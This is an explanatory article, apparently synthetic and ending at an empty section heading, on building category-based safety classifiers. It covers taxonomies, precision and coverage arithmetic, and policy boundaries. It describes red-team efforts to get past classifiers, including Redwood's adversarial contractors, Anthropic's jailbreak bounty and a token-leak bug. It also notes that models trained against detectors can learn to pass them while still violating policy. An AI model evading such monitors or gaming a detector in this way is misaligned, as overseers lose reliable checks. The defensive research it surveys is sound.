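# Building Safety Classifiers and Reward Models One Failure Category at a Time

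## What a category-by-category safety classifier is and what covering a category means

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether text falls into a category of unsafe content that a developer has defined. The text may be a user's request, an AI assistant's answer or a whole conversation. A reward model scores outputs, and developers use the scores to train another model to produce high-scoring outputs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the announcement of two classifiers that anyone may download, describes safety classifiers as a long-standing primary layer of defence for language models. It says each one separates safe from unsafe content "in a particular risk area".

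Much of the work on safety classifiers and reward models handles one kind of failure at a time. Developers name a kind of failure, such as help with writing malware, build a detector for it, and move on to the next. Each kind of failure they name and define is a failure category, and the full list of categories and definitions is a taxonomy. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers that run at once alongside a conversation with Claude, the company's assistant, each monitoring for a specific type of harm.

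The easiest detector to set up is an ordinary language model prompted with a written question. A developer can also fine-tune a language model on labelled examples, which takes more work at the start but costs less per item afterwards. Both are called guard models. A probe costs even less. It is a very small classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) instead of its words. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, compared these options in a 2025 report.

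The most visible use of a classifier is blocking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that when Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system sent certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers) to a weaker model. A classifier can also flag a conversation for people to decide on. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that classifiers flag a conversation for review if a user of its chat site Claude.ai mentions being under 18, and that the company disables accounts it confirms belong to minors.

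The last use is in training, where a detector of unsafe outputs can contribute to the reward signal that developers commonly build by asking people which of two answers they prefer. For example, when Anthropic's detection systems find harmful outputs, its staff can update the reward models. However, a model trained hard against any detector may learn to produce outputs that pass the detector but still violate the policy behind it.

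### The aim, and an early statement of it

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an abstract problem he called "learning with catastrophes". An agent works through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training the developer has an oracle, which might be a human reviewer, that can look at any transcript, real or invented, and determine whether it is catastrophic. Once the agent is at work, nobody can consult the oracle because there is no time to review each proposed action, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as immediate failure. Christiano measures a training method by the probability of a catastrophe and the reward the agent earns if none happens.

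A developer with unlimited calls to the oracle could solve the problem by searching every possible situation for one in which the agent acts catastrophically, adding that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeating until the search finds none. Because this search is exponentially large, Christiano suggested replacing it with an adversary, a second model trained to find such situations, though he did not expect this to work on its own.

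A safety classifier is an imitation of Christiano's oracle that is fast enough to run in deployment, but it makes mistakes that the oracle would not. A classifier built for one category, such as malware, also recognises only that category, while the oracle recognises any kind of catastrophe. A set of such classifiers can therefore replace the oracle only for the categories in its taxonomy.

### The build loop

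Suppose a company runs an assistant that holds one million conversations a day, and starts with three categories: fraud, malware and encouragement of self-harm. Real developers have described every step the company would take. Markov, Zhang and colleagues, who built OpenAI's moderation system, gave an early full account in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022).

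The third category is much harder to define than to name. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, uses a definition from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers responses enabling, encouraging or giving instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Someone still has to decide whether that definition covers a short story told by a character who cuts herself.

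Next the company needs examples, which are scarce. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, so a random draw of 10,000 prompts would yield about four. They began with synthetic text from the language model GPT-3, using prompt templates that varied the narrator, the setting and the writing level. Once they had a first classifier, they used it to choose which real traffic people should label. They picked some items at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. In the rare categories, this method found up to 22 times as many undesired examples as random sampling.

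After training, the classifier scores each item, and the company picks a threshold above which it flags items. The choice is a policy decision as much as a technical one. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it accepted this "safety margin" in order to miss fewer dangerous requests.

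Testing then shows what the classifier learned. An early version of OpenAI's system gave the bare phrase "black women" a high score for hate. The team responded with synthetic sentence pairs that applied the same insult once to a group of people and once to an object such as a blanket, so that neither the insult nor the mention of a group was enough by itself to produce a high score.

The last step before the next round is to look for failures that no category describes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff using a model built for long-running tasks saw kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

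The loop also repeats for a category that already has a detector. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define the category, got expert feedback, and used the new rules to produce training data. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

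### Recall, false-positive rate and precision

Three measures describe how well a detector does on its category. Recall is the share of true violations that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true violations. Plain accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, is nearly useless when violations are rare. If 100 of the million daily conversations encourage self-harm, a detector that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate but misses all 100.

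Precision depends heavily on how common the violation is. Suppose the assistant produces 500 conversations a day that help with fraud, 300 that help with malware and 100 that encourage self-harm. These rates are of a realistic order of magnitude. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs from its model GPT-5.4 Thinking would comply with its harassment policy before any other safeguard acted, which leaves about 466 violations per million outputs. Suppose also that each of the three classifiers has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The false-positive rate comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which reports that 0.05% of harmless queries were refused during a month of real traffic.

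| Category | Violations a day | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 500 | 475 | 500 | 49% |
| Malware | 300 | 285 | 500 | 36% |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 100 | 95 | 500 | 16% |

The detectors are equally good, yet five out of six self-harm flags are wrong. At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, the figure for Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers, the self-harm detector would raise about 3,800 false alarms a day, and only 2.4% of its flags would be correct.

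The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows the flag. Anthropic's self-harm classifier on Claude.ai triggers a banner with helplines, and showing that banner to 500 people who did not need it does little damage. Wrongly refusing 500 requests annoys paying customers, and sending 500 files to human review takes up a reviewer's working day. Developers ease the trade-off by using two stages. In Anthropic's newer system, a probe that needs little compute screens all the traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but does not cause a refusal.

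### One general classifier or many

A developer doesn't have to work by category. The Frontier Model Forum's report describes a detector with no taxonomy, in which a language model is given a text and asked whether it contains harmful content. This approach can reach high accuracy and reduce the success of attacks. It takes little time to build and has one threshold to tune. Because the question isn't limited to harms that somebody thought of in advance, the detector might catch a failure that has no name yet.

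It also produces one set of false alarms, while separate classifiers each add their own. The three in the example together raise about 1,500 a day. Thirty such classifiers would raise about 15,000, or 1.5% of all conversations, if each false alarm were on a different conversation.

But a general classifier can fail completely on a rare category without anybody noticing. In the example, a classifier that caught every case of fraud and malware but no encouragement of self-harm would have a recall of 89%. Markov and colleagues ran separate quality checks for each category because violations were so rare that overall agreement between labellers and auditors looked high however the labellers handled the difficult cases. An instruction to label "harmful" content is also very imprecise, and they found that imprecise instructions make labellers fall back on their own judgement, which produces inconsistent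 labels that confuse the model.

Categories also matter after detection, because a person in crisis needs a different response from a person writing ransomware. *GLiGuard* (2026), a guard model that sorts text into 14 types of harm, provides these labels so that developers can route items to the right policy and keep audit logs. It gives a safe-or-unsafe verdict as a separate task. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) screens users' requests and labels them by policy category, but its developers collapse the labels into safe or unsafe when they report benchmark results, so readers cannot tell from the combined score which categories are weak.

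Measurement is the strongest argument for categories, and it holds even where a general classifier performs better. A developer can run one broad detector and still label the test data by category, which is enough to reveal the missing self-harm cases. The arguments about routing and repair are more practical. For example, when Anthropic wanted to let more biology questions through, it could retrain its biology classifier.

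### Three meanings of "covered"

A company that says its system covers unsafe outputs may mean any of three quantities. Taxonomy coverage is the share of real failures, measured by frequency or by harm, that fall into a listed category. Detection coverage is the classifiers' recall within the listed categories. Traffic coverage is the share of the model's use that passes through the classifiers.

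Traffic coverage is easy to forget because testing a classifier does not measure it. For example, a self-harm classifier on a company's own chat site does not by itself screen conversations that reach the same model through another firm's product. Developers sometimes report their traffic coverage. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI monitors more than 99.9% of its own staff's traffic with coding agents (models that write and run software), and the unmonitored traffic is mostly in custom or local setups.

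If the three quantities are independent of one another, the share of all failures that the system catches is their product. With taxonomy coverage of 90%, detection coverage of 95% and traffic coverage of 80%:

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.684, or about 68%.

In the running example, suppose the assistant produces 1,000 failures a day. The three categories account for 900 of them, and the other 100 are of unlisted kinds. One conversation in five bypasses the classifiers, so they screen 720 of the 900 listed failures and catch 95% of those, or 684. That leaves 316 failures uncaught: 100 unlisted, 180 listed but never screened, and 36 screened but missed. A team that tracks only recall would work on the last group, which is the smallest. Raising recall from 95% to 99% would catch about 29 more failures a day, while sending all the traffic through the existing classifiers would catch 171 more.

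Independence is a strong assumption, because people who want malware have a reason to look for the unscreened route. If the unscreened fifth of the traffic contained half of the failures, the system would catch 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5, or 43%, of all failures, while the company could still truthfully report 80% traffic coverage. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's unmonitored 0.1%. That gap is negligible if the bespoke setups resemble the rest, but larger if people do their riskier work there.

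Counting failures by harm instead of frequency can change the result just as much. If each of the 100 unlisted failures does ten times the damage of a listed one, taxonomy coverage is still 90% by frequency but 47% by harm (900 out of 1,900), and the share of harm that the system catches drops from 68% to 36%.

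## Choosing the categories and writing their boundaries

The company in the running example started with fraud, malware and encouragement of self-harm. A real developer needs a source for its first list, and each of the usual ones leaves something out.

### Where a first list comes from

Category definitions can borrow their wording from the law. The taxonomy in *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), written for an NVIDIA safety dataset, has a privacy category that rules out anything that violates the privacy laws of Europe, California or China, among others. But a list taken from the law misses harm that is legal, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to skip meals, which may not break any statute.

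A company's usage policy can go further than the law, but it mainly sets rules for customers, so it tends to miss harm that occurs when the customer has done nothing wrong. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of a public forum thread. The request is harmless, but the summary may repeat abuse aimed at a real person.

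Developers can also copy from published taxonomies. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared safety standards, AI companies' usage policies and earlier benchmarks, and kept the categories that recurred, which gave 15 categories and 57 subcategories. Keeping only recurring categories filters out one organisation's peculiarities, but it can also filter out a new risk that only one organisation has noticed.

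Incident records show harm that has happened. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), for example, includes a taxonomy that Li and colleagues built from 499 publicly reported incidents. But these records miss harm that nobody notices or reports. Victims of fraud often complain, while a person who got working malware from a chatbot has good reason to keep quiet.

The last source is the model's own traffic. Software can group similar conversations into clusters, and staff can read a few from each. The clusters reflect what the company's users do, but they tend to miss rare failures. For example, Markov and colleagues found so little self-harm in the prompts they sampled that it might not form its own cluster.

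Traffic also can't show how people will use a feature that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) describes starting from the new capability and working out what could go wrong. When Claude became able to operate a computer, the company considered banking software, where automation could aid fraud, and communication tools, where it could aid phishing.

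A developer who combined all these sources would have far too many categories to train a detector for each. The MIT repository alone holds more than 1,700 coded risks. Developers therefore have to merge some entries and drop others, which is one reason published lists differ.

### Three published lists

The taxonomy in *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from MLCommons, has 12 categories. Aegis 2.0, the taxonomy of Ghosh and colleagues, has 12 core categories and nine finer ones, plus "Other" and "Needs Caution". NVIDIA's Nemotron guard models use nearly the same list. *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* lists 22 categories, those of Aegis 2.0 without "Other", and *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* lists 23. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a newer model that uses the Aegis 2.0 taxonomy by default and also accepts a policy written by the developer.

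| Subject | MLCommons | Aegis 2.0 and Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Violent Crimes | Violence; Threat |
| Sexual crime and sexual content | Sex-Related Crimes; Sexual Content | Sexual |
| Sexual abuse of children | Child Sexual Exploitation | Sexual (minor) |
| Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and Self-Harm | Suicide and Self Harm |
| Weapons | Indiscriminate Weapons; guns under Nonviolent Crimes | Guns and Illegal Weapons |
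| Other crime | Nonviolent Crimes | Criminal Planning/Confessions; Controlled/Regulated Substances; Fraud/Deception; Malware; Illegal Activity |
| Hate | Hate | Hate/Identity Hate |
| Harassment | No category of its own | Harassment |
| Damaging falsehoods about a living person | Defamation | No category of its own |
| Private information | Privacy | PII/Privacy |
| Copyright and similar rights | Intellectual Property | Copyright/Trademark/Plagiarism |
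| Medical, legal or financial advice | Specialized Advice | Unauthorized Advice |
| Swearing | None | Profanity |
| Conspiracy theories and political misinformation | None | Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy |
| Manipulation | None | Manipulation |
| High-risk government decisions | None | High Risk Gov Decision Making |
| Unethical but otherwise unclassified | None | Immoral/Unethical |

The longer Aegis 2.0 list doesn't cover twice as much as the MLCommons list. MLCommons puts everything from labour trafficking to hacking into Nonviolent Crimes, while Aegis 2.0 spreads similar material over at least five entries. Some of these entries overlap heavily. The Aegis 2.0 definition of Criminal Planning mentions theft, but in NVIDIA's own worked example the guard model classifies a question about shoplifting as Illegal Activity. Annotators use "Needs Caution" when they can't tell whether something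 is unsafe, so it isn't a kind of failure.

MLCommons also marks two of its categories, sexual content and specialized advice, as contextual. A developer can switch off the sexual content category in an app for adults but would want to keep it in a children's app. The other ten are meant as a minimum for every chatbot.

Even where two lists seem to agree, their definitions can differ. For example, the MLCommons self-harm definition explicitly allows a chatbot to encourage a user to take up smoking, because the smoker isn't trying to get hurt. Aegis 2.0 forbids this under Controlled/Regulated Substances, which includes tobacco and alcohol.

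Berlin and Swanda measured how much such differences matter by having one model, GPT-5.4, label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, under six definitions of each category. Four of the definitions came from published taxonomies, including those of MLCommons and the first version of Aegis. For hate speech, the labels from any two definitions differed on only 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. For nonviolent crime, they differed on 209 to 587 per 1,000. A customer therefore can't learn much from a developer's reported 95% recall on "nonviolent crime" without reading the definition.

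None of the three lists has an entry for an AI agent that deletes the wrong files or works around a restriction on what it may do. The lists grew out of moderating text, and *AILuminate* covers only exchanges of one prompt and one response, explicitly leaving out hazards that build up over a long conversation. Cisco, where Berlin and Swanda work, defines some newer kinds of failure, including the misuse of an agent's available actions.

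### Which category to build first

With a list in hand, the company has to choose which detector to build or improve first. It can rank the candidates by the harm that each project would prevent:

priority = violations per month × severity weight × gain in recall

The severity weight is the number of mild violations the company considers as bad as one violation of this kind. The gain in recall is how much the team expects the work to improve recall.

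Suppose a mild category has 200 violations a month, and the team thinks it can raise recall from 60% to 95%. With a severity weight of 1, the priority is 200 × 1 × 0.35 = 70. A severe category has two violations a month and a severity weight of 100, and the team expects to raise recall from 20% to 80%. Its priority is 2 × 100 × 0.60 = 120, so the team works on it first, even though this would catch 1.2 more violations a month, compared with 70 more for the mild category.

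The order depends on the choice of 100 as the weight. At a weight of 10, the severe category scores 12, far below the other category. The two score the same at a weight of about 58.

Published severity scales don't settle which category should go first. Anthropic has proposed a five-level scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If a company used such a scale for its categories and placed the severe one three levels above the mild one, it would need to replace "several times" with an exact number, because the order depends on it. Tripling the severity at each level gives a weight of 27, which puts the mild category first, while quadrupling it gives 64, enough to put the severe category first.

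Anthropic's 2025 account of how it assesses harm lists more qualitative factors, such as how many people the harm affects, how long it lasts and how likely it is. A company that turns these into a severity weight should leave out likelihood, because the number of violations already reflects it.

That number is also easy to get wrong because it must include the violations that the current detector misses. If the company counted only the violations it had caught, its count would include 120 of the 200 mild ones and, on average, 0.4 of the two severe ones. The priorities would then be 42 and 24, which reverses the order. Counting this way lowers a category's priority because its detector is bad.

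The amount of work each category takes also matters. If the severe category took twice as much work as the mild one, the same effort would prevent 60 units of harm in the severe category and 70 in the mild one. The expected gain is only a forecast, and a severe category may have too few examples to achieve it. Ghosh and colleagues write that they still needed more data for Sexual (minor) and Threat in particular.

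### Writing the boundary

A good definition describes both what is allowed and what isn't. MLCommons defines each category by describing acceptable and unacceptable responses. Its self-harm definition, for example, explicitly allows responses that describe suicide or give information about it.

General rules cover cases that the definitions leave open. *AILuminate* allows characters in a narrative to say things that the chatbot may not say to a user in conversation, so the earlier short story told by a character who cuts herself is acceptable in principle. Another rule forbids responses that enable self-harm or crime with information beyond common knowledge, so a story that included an obscure method in usable detail would still be a problem.

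The boundary is harder to draw when the same information helps both attackers and defenders. Anthropic's cybersecurity policy for Claude Fable 5, an unusually detailed public example, divides requests into four groups by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Group | What puts a request there | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Helps attackers far more than defenders, is openly criminal, or could do extreme harm | Ransomware; writing or debugging malware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
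| High-risk dual use | Part of ordinary security work, but dangerous without authorisation | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test it); developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | More useful for defence than attack | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
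| Benign use | Little or no chance of abuse | Secure coding; installing patches; reverse-engineering malware | Allow |

The examples define much of the boundary. Debugging malware is prohibited but reverse-engineering it is benign, although both involve studying malicious code closely. If the rule were only a one-line ban on "malware assistance", each labeller would have to guess whether it covered reverse-engineering.

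One boundary depends on what other models can do. Finding a software vulnerability counts as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't find it, and otherwise as low-risk. This makes sense as policy, since blocking Fable 5 achieves little when an attacker can use another model. But an example that is high-risk today may become low-risk after a competitor's next release, and the developer then has to relabel it before training on it again.

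Anthropic also lists related topics that its cybersecurity classifiers are not supposed to handle, including scams that involve no malware, cheating in games, web scraping and general financial crime. Other classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful. A list like this keeps a classifier's scope from gradually expanding to everything that involves a computer. Labellers can also use it to see that a fake investment offer, though fraudulent, isn't a cybersecurity violation.

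A classifier starts blocking before a request reaches the written boundary. The gap is the safety margin mentioned earlier, which includes both benign and low-risk dual-use requests. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

A blocked request for help with log analysis is still a false positive, and Anthropic's policy describes it as one. If the developer relabelled everything in the margin as a violation, the measured false-positive rate would fall, but users would see no difference. The margin would also be harder to narrow later, because the labels would no longer show which blocked requests were harmless.

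Aegis 2.0 instead gives doubtful cases their own label, "Needs Caution." This was the majority label for 3,840 of its 29,048 human-annotated examples, or about 13%. Ghosh and colleagues counted these as safe when they trained their classifiers, but a developer who wants a stricter system can count them as unsafe. Either choice is easy to reverse because the original label remains in the data.

### Do longer definitions produce better labels?

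Most published definitions are a sentence or a paragraph long. Berlin and Swanda tested whether much longer ones make labels more consistent. For each category, they wrote what they call a constitution, with required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. The harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long. Labellers using it should flag a conversation only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour such as threats or a sustained campaign.

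Each constitution also requires two separate labels, one for whether the user was trying to cause or obtain harm and one for whether harmful material appeared in the conversation. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the assistant refuses, the first label is positive and the second negative. The labels are reversed for the forum summary.

For the main test, Berlin and Swanda used WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They took 200 suspected violations and 1,000 likely negatives for each of three categories: harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime. Six models labelled every conversation twice, once with a paragraph-long definition and once with the constitution. Berlin and Swanda then weighted the results to match how often violations occur in real traffic (0.88% of conversations for harassment) and measured how often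 each model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6.

The largest improvement in 30 comparisons was in judging whether users intended harassment. Disagreement between GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 fell from 22.9 conversations per 1,000 to 0.4, a factor of 57. For harmful content in the hate speech category, disagreement between Gemini 3.1 and Opus 4.6 fell only from 2.5 to 1.7. Paragraph definitions of hate speech had already worked fairly well, so there was less to gain.

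The models were also more consistent than people. On the HarmBench conversations, three annotators who had the constitution for nonviolent crime were not unanimous in 301 cases per 1,000, compared with 84 for three models. Some annotators ignored rules they disagreed with. The constitution lists piracy as a crime, but three of four annotators didn't flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free, and there were about 100 similar cases.

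However, models can agree almost perfectly on labels even when the boundary is in the wrong place. The first harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures, and labels based on it missed 65% of the harassment in HarmBench. Of the 26 missed cases, 17 were requests to fabricate defamatory content about named politicians. After several rounds of revision, the labels still missed 48%.

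Part of the improvement may also come from flagging less. Under the harassment constitution, labellers are supposed to flag only unambiguous cases, which left as few as 16 positive examples in some tests. Fewer flags leave less room for disagreement, and a definition under which nothing counts as harassment would produce perfect agreement. Disagreement per 1,000 conversations can't separate this effect from better understanding of the rules, so a developer should also compare the labels on the positives alone.

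Models can also overlook the same gap in the rules. The six came from only three companies, and if they all handle a gap the same way, no disagreement will reveal it. Berlin and Swanda found one such gap through human annotators. Their hate speech constitution didn't cover genocide denial, and one of four annotators flagged a request for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated.

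Long definitions also need a capable model to apply them. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the GPT models tested, disagreed with Opus 4.6 much more often than the larger ones did, and in 93% of those disagreements it flagged too much. It tended to react to harmful keywords and skip the exclusions that followed. Ghosh and colleagues saw little benefit from detailed definitions when they trained a model with 8 billion parameters. Its average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.793 with full descriptions of the 12 core categories in the prompt and 0.787 with the category names alone, and training with the descriptions took five times as long. It makes sense to have a large model produce labels using the long definition, then train a small classifier on those labels.

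### Broad categories, overlaps and gaps

Narrow categories are easier to define, but they don't reliably make a classifier better at telling safe content from unsafe. When Ghosh and colleagues added the nine finer categories to the list, average F1 on safe-or-unsafe decisions rose from 0.787 to 0.803. But after they added examples of refusals to the training data, the shorter list did slightly better, at 0.813 against 0.808. Splitting a category also leaves fewer examples in each one. Most of the nine finer categories, which came from descriptions that annotators wrote when they chose "Other", had few examples.

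Overlap between categories causes little trouble if labellers mark every category that applies, but it causes problems if they pick only the best match. Berlin and Swanda's four annotators labelled a request for an anonymous note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs. The request is both harassment and hate speech, but two annotators didn't label it as harassment, probably because they saw it as hate speech. If a developer trains a separate harassment detector on such labels, the request becomes an example of acceptable text, and the detector learns to let similar requests through. Aegis 2.0 allows several labels but tells annotators to choose the smallest set that fits, which reduces overlap but risks this kind of false negative.

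Overlap between categories can also make a classifier's results look better than they are. Ghosh and colleagues report up to 94% accuracy in naming the violated category. They counted an answer as correct if it fell within the same broad theme as the true label, which is reasonable when categories overlap but doesn't show that the classifier can tell neighbouring categories apart.

A gap between two definitions is worse than an overlap, because no detector covers what falls into it. The MLCommons taxonomy has no general harassment category, and its hate category permits demeaning people for their profession. A chatbot that repeatedly insults a named nurse for being a nurse would violate the taxonomy only if the insults amounted to something like intimidation or psychological abuse, which come under Nonviolent Crimes. MLCommons may well accept this, since it set out to define a minimum. OpenAI's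 moderation policy closes the gap by explicitly counting hateful content about groups without protected status, such as chess players, as harassment.

Revising a definition can also open gaps. While revising their harassment constitution, Berlin and Swanda moved threats made for phishing or fraud to nonviolent crime. A change like this is safe only if the category receiving the material covers it from the same day. Berlin and Swanda use an AI model to check all the constitutions for contradictions and for material that no category covers, but they haven't measured how reliably it finds them. A developer can do a basic version of this check by hand by recording, for every exclusion in every definition, either which other category covers the excluded material or that the company has decided to allow it.

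## Training and setting the threshold for a single category

Once it has a written definition, the company in the running example can build its self-harm detector. It collects violations, such as a reply that praises a user for skipping meals, and near misses, such as a reply that tells a worried parent what skipping meals does to the body. A classifier trained without near misses can score well in training just by detecting the topic, and it will then flag the reply to the parent. Two people label each example independently, and a third settles disagreements. The company trains a model on most of the examples, uses some of the rest to pick a threshold, and keeps the remainder for a final test. Then people try to get violations past the classifier, and the company adds whatever gets through to the training data and trains again.

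In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to push this procedure as far as it would go on one narrow category.

### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that was supposed to continue stories without ever injuring a character. Christiano had proposed the project, which resembles his problem of learning with catastrophes. Human labellers acted as the oracle during training, and a classifier had to replace them afterwards.

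The system received three sentences of a story and added a fourth. A language model fine-tuned on fan fiction proposed a sentence, and the classifier rejected it if it seemed to introduce a physical injury. Redwood picked this category because people without expertise can recognise an injury and fairly small models can do the task acceptably.

The first training set had 166,210 story excerpts with their continuations. Redwood chose stories with more injuries than usual, but still only about 10% of the examples were injurious. Contractors labelled each example injurious, not injurious or unsure. Redwood counted "unsure" as injurious so that the classifier would err towards rejection. It also repeated the injurious examples up to five times because the harmless ones outnumbered them.

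Three rounds of attack followed. In the first, contractors wrote examples and submitted those they considered injurious but the classifier scored below 5%. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, and Redwood kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. In the third, contractors used an editing tool that suggested changes likely to lower the score. After each round, labellers checked the new examples and Redwood trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

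The checks were necessary because labellers marked just 46% of the 1,492 training examples from the first round as injurious, even though contractors were supposed to submit only injuries. Either the definition of injury was unclear, even for a category this simple, or contractors stretched it to get past the classifier.

Redwood could set its threshold very low, at a score of about 0.2%, because after a false alarm the language model simply generated another continuation. To choose the threshold, Redwood had contractors compare filtered continuations with unfiltered ones. If they preferred the filtered ones 50% of the time, filtering had not made the writing worse. Redwood chose the lowest threshold at which it was confident that this rate stayed above 48%. At that threshold, the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. Few products could do the same, because few people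 would use an assistant that refused a quarter of harmless requests.

The final classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious examples in a fresh set of 100,033, a recall of 99.9%. The original classifier, trained before the attacks, also missed two. The extra training helped only against people trying to fool the classifier. With the editing tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. Most examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so retraining had left old weaknesses in place and added few new ones.

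Half an hour of a contractor's time is little protection if a single failure counts as a catastrophe, and the team later concluded that it had fallen well short of its aim. In about 40 minutes, one member wrote an example with an explicit and very violent death, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. Most of those were borderline, because contractors were told to push the score as low as they could while keeping an injury in the text. Redwood also updated the classifier only once during the last round, so a contractor who found a way to fool it could keep using the same method.

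Even one category was hard, with a definition that any reader can apply and well over 100,000 labelled examples. This doesn't prove that the task is impossible, because the classifier had 304 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Ziegler and colleagues blamed some of the failures on their own training choices. They expected larger models to do substantially better, but they also expected the same basic problem to remain, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

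### Generating examples from written rules

Redwood paid people to write or edit its hardest examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic instead had language models write such examples, following written rules. They wanted to stop Claude from giving people detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, they call the rules a constitution, a term Berlin and Swanda later used for their long definitions.

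The constitution lists permitted content as well as forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted list includes naming common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. A language model with helpfulness training but no refusal training writes requests that span both lists, then writes a harmful and a harmless answer to each request. The permitted entries therefore produce many near misses, and Sharma and colleagues found these entries essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

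Another model removes any text that is a refusal. Further steps translate and paraphrase the examples, and add attempts to get around the safeguards, so that the classifier doesn't learn just one style of writing. Finally, Anthropic mixes in ordinary harmless requests and answers collected from contractors.

If the policy changes, the developer can edit a rule and generate new data with the same process, which Redwood could not have done with its contractors. But the labels come largely from the instructions given to the writing model, so a label is wrong if the model is told to write something harmful and produces something vague and useless. Synthetic requests may also differ from what users type. Anthropic's researchers later named data closer to real traffic as one way to improve the classifiers.

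Developers can't use this method for some categories. For example, possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, so a developer can't simply generate some. When OpenAI built a classifier for such images, it trained and tested it on access-controlled data from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives reports of this material (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*).

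Anthropic's 2025 system had one classifier for requests and one for answers. The answer classifier has to work while the assistant is still writing, because the user sees each word as it appears. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If an answer has T tokens, the training process minimises

loss = λ × L_text + Σ L(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T.

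Here y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. L is large when p_t is far from y. L_text, weighted by λ, is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which keeps the model from drifting too far towards its new task. In use, the system cuts off the answer as soon as p_t passes the threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. The participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

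One report looked like a success at first because a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful content. Stress-testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error, so developers should test the complete system that users will reach.

The version that people attacked for 3,000 hours refused too many harmless requests for general use. Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version focused on chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks held out of training, the model refused over 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The refusal rate on real Claude.ai traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the compute required rose by 23.7%. The long human test and the small rise in refusals come from different classifiers, so the results don't establish that one system achieved both.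 Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty programme on the first generation of classifiers had found one universal jailbreak.

### Why most flags for a rare violation are wrong

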